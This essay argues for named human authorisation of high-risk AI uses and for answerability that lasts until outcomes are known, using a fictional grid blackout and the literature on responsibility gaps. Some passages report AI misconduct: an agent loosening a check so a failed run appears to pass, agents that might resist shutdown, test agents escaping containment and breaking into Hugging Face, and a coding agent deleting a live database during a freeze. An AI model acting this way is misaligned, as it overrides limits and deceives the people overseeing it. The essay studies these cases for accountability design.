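# Named human authorisation of high-consequence AI, and responsibility that lasts until outcomes are known

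## The claim, its premises and its terms

Named authorisation of AI is the idea that an identified human institution should explicitly approve any use of artificial intelligence that could do severe or irreversible harm before that use goes ahead. The institution should still have to answer for its approval when the results appear, which may take years. The idea has no single author. Its parts come from moral philosophy, public administration, financial regulation, safety engineering and the AI policy disputes of 2025 and 2026. Writers in these fields use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" to mean quite different things.

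### The electricity case

A regional electricity agency lets an AI system control the switching on its network. Switching means opening and closing the breakers that determine which lines carry power to which towns. Human operators used to do this from a control room, where one still sits at night. A supplier built the system, the agency's engineers tested it for a year, a safety committee reviewed the tests, and the director of operations signed the approval. During the tests, an engineer chose a setting that prioritises readings from one type of sensor over all others.

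After six years without a problem, a sensor of that type fails on a night of heavy ice. The system sends power down a line that cannot carry it, and a third of the region loses electricity for two days in winter. Several people who depend on medical equipment at home die. By then the director has retired, the engineer works abroad, and every member of the safety committee has left the agency. Investigators find the director's signature within an hour, but nobody at the agency can tell them why the director signed.

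### Senses of "responsible"

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed the senses of "responsible" and illustrated them with a sea captain (quoted in Karin Boxer's chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*). The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, that is, sane. The courts held him legally responsible for the deaths, and he was morally responsible for them too. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted the list to AI systems, assuming that the people involved have the mental capacities they need.

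Causal responsibility is the widest of Hart's senses. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the causes of the blackout include the ice, the failed sensor, the AI system, the engineer's setting, the director's signature and perhaps the night operator's failure to step in. This does not show that the engineer deserves blame, any more than it shows that the ice does, because causing a harm is ordinarily a condition of moral or legal responsibility for it but is never enough by itself.

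Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job or office. Hart thought that people reserve the word "responsibilities" for fairly extensive duties that need attention over a long period, so a soldier whose officer tells him to pick up one piece of rubbish has a duty but not a responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of responsibility prospective, and contrasts it with the retrospective kind, in which others judge a person for what she has done. In the electricity case, keeping the switching safe is part of the director's job, whoever holds it. The duty passed to a successor when the old director retired, so she holds it on the night of the blackout, although she approved nothing.

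Porter and colleagues warn against assigning blame solely by a person's role in an organisation. They criticise UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for its claim that responsibility and liability should "always" fall on people according to their role, because events that nobody expected can cause harm even when no role-holder has done wrong.

In institutional use, attributability means that an outsider can trace a decision to an identified person or body. The electricity case meets this definition because the signature is in the file. But having a name on file doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to explain the decision.

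That duty is answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treated the ability to answer with reasons as the most basic kind of responsibility, and divided answers into justifications and excuses. A justification claims that the action was right, all things considered. An excuse concedes that it was not, but claims that the person had good reason to be as frightened or confused as he was when he did it. A bad answer still counts as an answer. If the old director came back and told the investigators that the test results had looked sound to him, he would have answered, even if it then emerged that he had misread them.

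Liability is exposure to legal or other penalties, or to paying compensation. In common-law countries it usually arises through negligence, which Porter and colleagues break down into a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. Vicarious liability allows a court to hold an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. The agency may therefore have to pay for what its engineer did six years ago, even if everyone who works there now has acted properly. It may also settle the claims without anyone explaining the decision. Conversely, a director can explain everything to an inquiry and owe nothing.

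Boxer also reports Hart's observation that when people say a living person *was* responsible for an outcome, they mean that he caused it, and when they say he *is* responsible, they mean that he is liable for it. The engineer *was* responsible for the blackout, but the argument for named authorisation concerns whether anyone *is* responsible for it six years later.

### The moral philosophers' versions

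Philosophers who write about moral responsibility use some of the same words more narrowly. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that ordinary moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of responsibility, one for each term in the title. He developed them in *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) summarised in a review. In Talbert's summary, an action is attributable to a person if it expresses her character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about reasons, and the fitting responses are approval and disapproval. She is accountable for it if it shows how much regard she has for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

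The old director could deserve all three kinds of criticism for one signature. Suppose he approved the system without reading the test reports, because he wanted the project finished and gave no thought to the households on the network. People might despise him as a careless man, think his judgement poor, and resent his indifference to them. These criticisms don't depend on a record or an office, and he would deserve them just as much if nobody ever found his signature.

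One feature of Shoemaker's account of answerability applies well to institutions. As Talbert explains it, an answerable person can be asked why she did something *instead of* not doing it, and she must have been able to weigh the reasons for and against. A person who authorises something is in that position, because she could have refused.

Replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is morally responsible for something if they are open, in principle, to demands that they justify it. This matters for slow harms because it holds even if nobody is in a position to make the demand or the person no longer remembers their reasons. By this standard, the old director remains morally answerable for his signature however long ago he retired. Institutional answerability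 is easier to lose, since it requires someone with a right to ask, and an employee's duty to reply may end with the job. Named authorisation is an attempt to secure institutional answerability, and from here on the terms have their institutional meanings.

### Accountability

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, thought that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

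The relationship usually has three stages: information, debate and judgement. First, the actor has to tell the forum what it did and how things turned out, and after a failure it generally has to give reasons too. A parliamentary committee looking into the blackout would want the test reports and the signed approval. The forum can then challenge the information or the conduct itself, for example by asking why no test included a failed sensor. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's examples include fines, disciplinary measures, a minister's resignation, a veto over the actor's decisions, and the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

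Scholars disagreed about whether the last stage belongs in the definition. Bovens included it because, he argued, an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely passing on information. The forum does not have to impose consequences. Bovens chose that word over "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and partly because forums sometimes approve of what they find and reward it.

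Bovens's definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. If the agency published its test reports on a website, that would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. If it asked local residents for their views before installing the system, that would be consultation. Control is wider than accountability, since a minister can order the agency to switch the system off without asking it to justify anything. Accountability in Bovens's sense also concerns conduct that has already taken place, whereas authorisation comes before the conduct.

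### Authorisation

An authorisation is an explicit decision, made in advance by a body with the power to refuse, to allow a stated use on stated conditions. The authoriser is the person, office or organisation that gives it.

The power to authorise comes from a rule. Gardner discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a justice of the peace can marry a couple but a police chief who knows the words just as well cannot, because the law gives effect only to the justice's words. In the same way, the engineers may connect the system to the network only once the director of operations has signed.

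Authorisation is different from advice. A consultant who tells the agency that the system is safe may understand it far better than the director does, but cannot permit or forbid its use.

Permission by silence is harder to spot, because from outside it can look like approval. Suppose the agency had connected the system for a six-month trial, and nobody had objected or switched it off when the trial ended. The system would control the network just as it does in the original case, but investigators would have no decision to trace and nobody to ask for the reasons behind one.

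Monitoring happens while the system runs. The night operator watches the screens and may be able to intervene when something looks wrong. She did not decide that the system should control the network, and she had no power to refuse that decision.

Ratification is approval after the event. If the agency's board voted in the third year to endorse a system already in operation, the vote could not prevent anything that had happened in the first two years. It might authorise further use from then on, if the board really could have said no and the vote met any other conditions for a valid authorisation.

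### The argument

A consequential use of AI is one whose failure could cause severe, widespread or irreversible harm, especially to people who did not accept the risk. The argument about such uses has five premises.

1. Some uses of AI can do grave harm to people who did not choose the risk.
2. AI systems cannot answer for harm, and where many people contribute to it, perhaps no one can.
3. Explicit prior authorisation creates someone who must answer.
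4. People who expect to answer for a decision make it more carefully.
5. Authorisation works in this way only if the duty to answer lasts until the outcomes are known.

The conclusion is that consequential uses of AI need named, lasting authorisation.

The argument draws on more than one tradition. Its first premise is familiar from safety engineering, and researchers who build AI systems also state versions of it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys machines that form hypotheses and test them in laboratory experiments, and warns that such machines could link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. In the electricity case, the risk fell on households that had no say in how the agency ran its switching.

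The second premise joins a claim about machines to a claim about organisations. AI systems are not legal persons, as Porter and colleagues point out, so they can have no legal duties or liability. Most philosophers also deny that such systems can be morally responsible, arguing that they lack consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. The claim about organisations is known as the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. Bovens describes decisions that pass through a number of desks and committees before they take effect, so that outsiders can hardly tell who contributed what. Together, these difficulties may create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer though no one meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

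The third premise is that authorisation is supposed to help because it puts one identifiable decision among all those small contributions. The authoriser could have refused, so a forum can ask why they did not. The fourth premise, which comes largely from public administration, is that a procedure for judging past conduct also affects future decisions. Bovens observes that many officials anticipate a forum's unfavourable judgement and adjust their policies to avoid it.

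The fifth premise concerns time. Bovens notes that members of committees and departments often leave before their ideas take effect, or before it is obvious that the ideas worked badly. He calls the decisions they leave behind "orphaned decisions", and the approval in the electricity case is one.

Premises 3 and 4 give separate reasons for the conclusion. Someone who doubts that the prospect of an inquiry makes officials more careful could still accept named authorisation because the families of the dead deserve an answer from someone. Someone else might care little about explanations afterwards and want the system only because it makes officials more careful beforehand. Premise 5 bears on both reasons. If the old director knew when he signed that he would retire within two years and that nobody could question him afterwards, he had less reason to read the test reports, and the families would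 have no one to ask.

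## Why someone must answer when an AI system causes harm

The second premise is that AI systems cannot answer for harm and that, when many people contribute to it, perhaps no one can. The problem of many contributors is much older than AI. Political theorists described it in governments, and computer ethicists later adopted their idea.

### Many hands

The usual responses to the problem of many hands among public officials are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) thought that both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and he argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and what they chose.

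Thompson carried this approach further in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He adopts the standard view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials have familiar excuses on both counts, and Thompson thinks many of them fail. The old director of the electricity agency might say that if he had refused to sign, his deputy would have signed. The deputy could say the same about the next person in line. If the excuse works for one, it works for all, and then no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same.

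On Thompson's account, even if the director could not have known which setting an engineer would choose, he is responsible if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Thompson concedes that after a large disaster, investigators may blame everyone as much as they deserve and still find that the harm far exceeds the sum of their faults. The engineer's choice was a small error, if it was an error at all, yet several people died. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and correct faults in the organisation's structure. They would know the organisation well and be independent enough to resist pressure. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. Named authorisation resembles this proposal, but an authoriser approves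 a particular use, whereas Thompson's overseers look after the structure of an organisation.

Sometimes a forum could name individuals but decides not to. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, but its 567-page report deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this decision had a serious drawback, because a report that ignores individuals gives later decision-makers inadequate guidance.

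The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and found it at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Separate teams write separate parts of it, often using code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may itself be at fault. After the blackout, investigators might have to decide whether the fault lay in the supplier's code, the engineer's setting, the connection to the breakers or the sensor. Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the problem in a paper on machine learning, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

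Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group selects the data, another chooses the type of model, others compare many training runs and keep the best result, and another group monitors the system in use. Many developers start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and many people contributed to that model too. Developers can also use a model's expected error rate as an excuse. If they announce that a skin-cancer detector is right 94% of the time, they can describe any cancer it misses as one of the errors they expected. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harm to a pre-trained component as a technical challenge that people can address. Having so many people involved makes it hard to find the person who should answer for a harm, but it doesn't prove that no such person exists.

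### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) made the stronger claim that, with some machines, investigators could know exactly what everyone did and still find no one it would be fair to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
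2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has that control.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither of them can fully predict or control what it does.
4. Such a machine may therefore cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the first step by imagining a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society bears the loss.

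The second step concerns the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. By running the machine as the manual describes, the operator signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias extends this to things that need no written manual, such as candles. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

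Learning upsets this arrangement because a manual cannot describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned. Matthias's example is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the best average waiting time. But they learn by trial and error, so they must make some errors along the way, and no one chose this particular error. A human supervisor cannot always catch such errors, because many of these machines work too fast or have better information than the supervisor.

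The third step is weaker now that many AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, although their makers still cannot predict everything they will do. A more serious difficulty is that Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, even though liability often does not require control, as an employer's vicarious liability shows. So the argument establishes at most a gap in moral responsibility.

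Even there, Matthias leaves room for someone to answer. In his footnotes he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* adaptive lifts if it did not warn buyers of the dangers, and that society sometimes decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He sets these points aside because he is asking who is responsible for one particular act of the machine. He dismisses statistics for the same reason. Learning that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not help the stranded executive. But an authoriser decides on that sort of evidence. The old director could not have known what the system would do on the night of the ice storm, but he could have known how often it failed in tests and what happened when it did.

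### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked the same question about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are plainly trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's AI system understood the situation and had reasons for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime.

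Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself could be held responsible. The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer accepted a risk when she sent the weapon out, as an officer does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it seems to blame her for its choice. The weapon could be responsible only if it could be punished, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. An army could destroy the weapon, but Sparrow doubts that this would punish it.

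Sparrow argues from the idea that a sufficiently autonomous machine acts for reasons of its own, rather than from unpredictability, as Matthias does. He also explains more fully why a gap would matter. In his view, someone must accept responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, or it must be possible to hold someone responsible for it, because otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin. He also holds that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to learn who was responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically makes this impossible.

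The families in the electricity case can make a similar demand, and in some ways they are better placed to do so, because they depended on the agency and were not at war with it.

### Could the machine answer?

Some recent work revives the option that Sparrow dismissed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, often without approval of each step.) The owner dies, but the agent keeps running and causes harm years later. Volunteers around the world may have written its code, so there may be no obvious person to sue.

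The paper bases its solution on maritime law. Ships can do great damage, and their owners may be hidden behind shell companies in distant countries, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can have the ship seized and sold. Similarly, a legal system could register AI agents, give each one a stable identity, and let courts seize their funds or stop their software. Leibo and colleagues do not think this requires anyone to decide whether the agent is conscious.

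Such a scheme would create liability where there is no owner to bear it, and it might compensate victims, but they would still have nobody to ask why the agent was running. The person who launched it knew why, or should have, but is dead by the time the harm occurs. For someone to give reasons for releasing such an agent, a decision has to be made before the launch.

Penalties on a machine also do little to make it careful. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory compares a scientist and an AI agent, each trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. Either could loosen a check so that the run appears to succeed. The scientist knows that this could end her career. The agent may be just as able to predict what the change would hide, but it has no career to lose. Engineers can usefully retrain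 it or shut it down afterwards, but that prospect does not restrain it when it acts. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

DeBardeleben considers whether engineers should give AI systems something to lose. He thinks this could backfire, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. His argument does not depend on any view about machine consciousness. If people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions, then those who build, approve and operate the system are the ones who need to expect questions.

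### The decision to deploy

The best replies to Matthias and Sparrow focus on the people who deploy the machine. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who decides whether to deploy the weapon has some control over whether it causes harm, even if she cannot dictate what it does next.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. They accept that an agent with partial competence can create a responsibility gap. For example, when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, no one was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But a militia leader who arms children and leads them into villages is responsible for the killings, even if the children were nearly old enough to answer for themselves.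 Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is also negligent, though less seriously. Both adults gave a dangerous task to someone who was not fit to do it alone.

This seems right about Sparrow's aircraft if its commanders knew that it might attack people who were surrendering. It is less convincing where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Simpson and Müller explain such cases using the example of a bridge. Its designers have to decide how much weight, cold and flooding it should withstand, and how reliable it should be given its cost and who would suffer if it fell. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge falls in conditions that it should have survived, the engineer, the inspector or a driver with an overweight truck is responsible. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be no one to blame,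 because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

Drugs are slightly different. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, one case cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, because the answer depends on what happened to everyone else who took it. Simpson and Müller hold that a company can be responsible for harm from a product it knows to be dangerous without being blameworthy for it. They also say that public authorities have a moral duty to test and license products whose risks people cannot judge for themselves, or which impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

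Their account changes what the families should ask about the blackout. If the agency required the system to survive a failed sensor in heavy ice, somebody built, tested or used it badly. If it did not, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what happened that night. Even so, someone should be able to explain why the agency accepted that risk on behalf of people who needed electricity to stay alive.

Recent incidents with AI agents support the emphasis on earlier human decisions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben notes that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human directed them individually. But OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced attacks, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment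 that failed. He thinks that people who say the model "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the mistake of treating the machine as the one that decided to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for an agent that can give itself moral law. An agent that deletes a company's database is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. People set its permissions, designed its training and approved its deployment. Medsker and Virmani still think that no one may be held accountable for the harm, because no one person controlled every link in the chain, the system acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the law did not anticipate it. The first reason is the problem of many hands. Once people stop treating the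 machine as the one that decided, they still have to work out which of a great many human decisions mattered.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks that armies have already solved the problem of who answers when an autonomous weapon causes harm, because the chain of command distributes responsibility among the people in it. Few companies that deploy AI have anything as clear as a chain of command.

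### Different gaps

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards holding people responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine, as it has adapted before. He has a point, since people usually look for someone to answer for an accident. But they can adapt the practice badly, for instance by blaming whichever employee was nearest, so its flexibility doesn't guarantee that the right person will answer.

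Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci offer a response that is more useful for authorisation, dividing the gap into four. In a culpability gap, no one deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain their actions to those affected, and in a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. In an active responsibility gap, people who design or use a system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm or cannot carry them out. Matthias was writing about culpability. A named authoriser could close the public accountability gap after the blackout and still deserve no blame. If she took the job seriously beforehand, she would also help with active responsibility.

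The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that people are horrified by autonomous weapons partly because they think there will be no one to punish. People will still want to punish someone when a robot causes harm, even though the robot is not a fit target and the humans involved may not deserve it. John Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. One danger is that people will pick a scapegoat, and a named authoriser is an obvious candidate.

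Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs or harms someone, and handing them to a machine might relieve people of the burden of making them. Suppose the electricity system has to cut off one of two towns to save the rest of the network. A night operator who had to choose might blame herself for years, and sparing her that is a real benefit. But that benefit is not a reason to excuse the agency from answering for the outcome. People in the town that lost power can reasonably ask what rule the system followed and who approved it, and the agency can tell them even if no person chose their town that night.

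### Taking responsibility by choice

Maximilian Kiener (2022) grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether a person can fill one by declaring that she takes responsibility. Other declarations can change what people are permitted or obliged to do. A patient's consent makes it permissible for a surgeon to operate, and a person who promises to meet a friend acquires a duty to do so. Kiener argues that a person can make herself *answerable* for harm that an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. He rejects an earlier proposal under which a commander accepts, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do.

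Authorisation looks like an undertaking of this kind. When the director signs, he seems to say that people may come to him if things go wrong.

A person who authorises an AI system may only be volunteering for blame. Sparrow concluded that if we insist on holding the officer responsible, we will sometimes blame her entirely for actions she could not control. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this passage as part of the classic statement of the problem. Thompson describes the opposite abuse, in which officials who could not have prevented a failure "take responsibility" for it and suffer no consequences. A minister who does this may look honourable while making it harder to find out what happened.

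Kiener distinguishes blameworthiness, which nobody can take on by announcing it, from duties, which people can take on by promising. If an accountant at the electricity agency told the families to blame her for the blackout, they would have no reason to resent her, however sincere she was. But if she promised to find out what went wrong and explain it to them, and then did nothing, they would have a complaint against her. They would have it even though she did not make the decision that killed their relatives.

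The same is true of the new director. She approved nothing, but the morning after the blackout she can promise to give the families an account and make sure the agency compensates them. She can report what the file contains, but she cannot give the old director's reasons as her own, and if nobody recorded them, she may never learn them.

The old director's position was different because he took on the duty before the harm and could have refused to sign. His signature gave him a duty to explain, but it was also a decision he could make well or badly on the evidence he had. If he read the tests and weighed the risk sensibly, he may have to face the families without deserving their anger. If he signed without reading anything, he deserves blame for that, and would even if the sensor had never failed. Either way, he does not have to pretend that he controlled every switch. An authoriser with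 no power to refuse, or no access to the evidence, would be much closer to the accountant's position.

### Traceable, but without an answer

A signature can show who approved a system even when nobody can explain why the risk was acceptable. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) treats identifying the approver and explaining the approval as separate problems. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its author runs an AI company, but the distinction doesn't depend on his authority.

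Walton's example is a firm that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system learned from the firm's past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter reads the ranking and decides whom to advance. She can overrule it, and the firm knows who approved each candidate. But she has inherited a definition of merit from data she never examined. If a rejected applicant asks why the firm counts certain qualities as merit, perhaps no one has ever considered the question.

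A tracing gap exists when nobody can connect an outcome to a person or body. When someone can make that connection, but the person or body never judged the matter on which the outcome depended, there is an answering gap. Better records help with the tracing gap but may do nothing for the answering gap. Walton thinks much of the work on meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep effective control over what AI systems do, can close the tracing gap and leave the answering gap open. In his view, closing the answering gap requires someone to judge what the system is for, what standards it must meet, whether its outputs meet those standards, whether to act on the outputs, and what final form the result should take.

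It is more reasonable to expect a director of operations to judge the risks of grave harm, and to satisfy himself that competent people have judged the rest, than to expect him to examine every setting in a control system. The stricter standard would disqualify almost everyone who runs a large organisation, and the agency employs engineers so that he does not have to meet it.

On Smith's account of answerability, a person who fails to do this can still be questioned. The families can ask the old director why he signed without looking. Suppose he says he had never heard of the sensor setting and trusted the committee. He would have explained his signature, perhaps badly, but he still could not tell the families why the agency had accepted the risk of relying on one type of sensor in heavy ice, because the engineer had thought of it as a technical choice, the committee had never discussed it,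 and nobody had decided that the risk was worth taking.

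## When authorisation is needed and what a valid one contains

The electricity agency followed its approval procedure but never judged the risk that mattered. To avoid this, an organisation has to recognise which uses of AI need an authorisation and make sure that whoever signs has judged the risk.

### Consequential uses

Whether a use of AI is consequential depends on how badly a failure could hurt one person (severity) and how many people it could hurt (scale). Either can be enough. A fault in software that sets a patient's dose of a heart drug could kill that patient without affecting anyone else. A fault in a payments system might kill nobody but still leave a million households unable to buy food for a weekend.

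Harm is irreversible if nobody can later restore what people lost. The agency restored the power in two days, and it can pay the families, but it can't bring back their relatives. The test applies to the harm, not to the machine's action. Sending an email can't be undone, for example, but it usually does no harm and so doesn't meet the test.

Third parties are people who bear a risk without having agreed to it. A climber who trusts an AI weather forecast has chosen to rely on it, but the households on the network were not asked and could not refuse. Someone who could refuse should therefore have considered the risk on their behalf.

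Delay weakens other safeguards, though it doesn't make the harm itself worse. If a faulty system hurts people in its first week, they complain, and its owner fixes it or switches it off. If the harm takes six years to appear, every trial before then looks like a success, and more people come to depend on the system.

No formula combines these features, but they should not be averaged. US federal agencies rate the damage that a security failure in a computer system could do by scoring loss of secrecy, corruption of data and loss of service separately, and for most systems they apply the highest score to the whole system. The same approach suits severity, scale and irreversibility, because a use that could kill someone should need approval even if it scores low on everything else. Exposure of third parties and delay strengthen the case for approval where the harm is already serious, but they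 are not enough by themselves. For example, software that leaves the lights on in an office and gradually annoys the neighbours should not need an authoriser.

The decision about whether a project needs authorisation should ignore its safeguards. A project team usually believes in its own safeguards, and if they count at this stage, the team can conclude that a disaster is unlikely and that nobody needs to approve anything. The authoriser has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

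### Field, capability or action

A large organisation can't weigh all these features for every proposal, so it needs a quick rule for deciding which proposals to send to an authoriser. The rule could depend on the field in which people will use the system, what the underlying model can do, or the type of action the system takes.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by the field in which they are used. Annex III lists these fields, and the National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. A separate high-risk category covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for the listed fields now begin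 on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

A system can be classed as high-risk without anyone authorising it. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently need an assessment by an outside body, and suppliers assess the others themselves. A supplier may also conclude that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk. It must then write down that assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. This is a good rule, because a decision that no approval is necessary should also be recorded.

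The electricity agency's system may not even count as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the category covers AI that serves as a "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation's revised definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the explanatory text, systems intended solely for automation or service efficiency have no safety function. A supplier that sold its switching software as automation could rely on that text. Lawyers for the families would reply that the software's failure plainly endangered people, and they would have the better argument.

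Requiring authorisation only in listed fields misses dangerous uses elsewhere. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent made by the company Replit that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on all changes. Software maintenance is not on the EU's list, but if the database had held a hospital's allergy records, the same mistake could have killed patients.

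Developers of frontier models often draw the line by capability instead. Their safety policies set thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards before the release of a model that reaches one. Some governments have also begun to intervene in release decisions. Capability thresholds suit a general-purpose model, since nobody knows every field in which people will use it. But they would miss the switching system, a specialised program that could not help anyone build a weapon and that became dangerous when the agency connected it to the breakers.

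The remaining option is to require approval for certain actions, above all irreversible ones. Li and colleagues' model of an agent at work helps explain why those actions need special treatment. Suppose each step has a probability of at least *p* of being correct if every earlier step was correct. The probability that *L* consecutive steps are all correct is then at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep this lower bound at or above a target *t*, the designer can allow at most ln *t* ÷ ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down. With illustrative values of 0.95 for *p* and 0.5 for *t*, a check must come at least every 13 steps.

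Each of those stretches is guaranteed only a slightly better than even chance of going right. That may be tolerable if a reviewer at the end can correct any errors, but the guarantee is useless if the sixth step deletes the only copy of a database. Li and colleagues therefore want checks immediately before irreversible actions as well as at regular intervals.

A rule that requires authorisation for each irreversible action would still miss the blackout. A breaker that opens can close again a few seconds later, so no single switching action looks irreversible, but a series of them on an icy night caused irreversible harm. The rule also covers many irreversible actions that don't matter, including nearly every email an agent sends.

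The electricity case might therefore cross none of the three lines. Using them together would be safer, so that a proposal crossing any one of them gets a closer look at the harm it could do. Tools with several uses need a further rule. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets AI policy for the federal government, lets agencies treat such a tool as a single use at its highest level of risk, or register each use separately with its own owner.

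### The parts of a valid authorisation

The authoriser must have the power to refuse, either by law or under the organisation's own rules, and must be able to use it in practice. If the agency had already dismantled its old control room, the director could have refused only by leaving the region without electricity. The decision therefore has to come before the organisation commits itself. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, agencies there must assess the risks of an AI use during the design phase, while they are still working out what they need.

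An authorisation needs to specify the version of the system, its important settings, its purpose and the places where it may operate. Otherwise a system approved for one district can end up being used across the whole region without anyone deciding that it should be. The Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Accountability* advises agencies to consider what new assessment and testing they need when the scope of a use changes.

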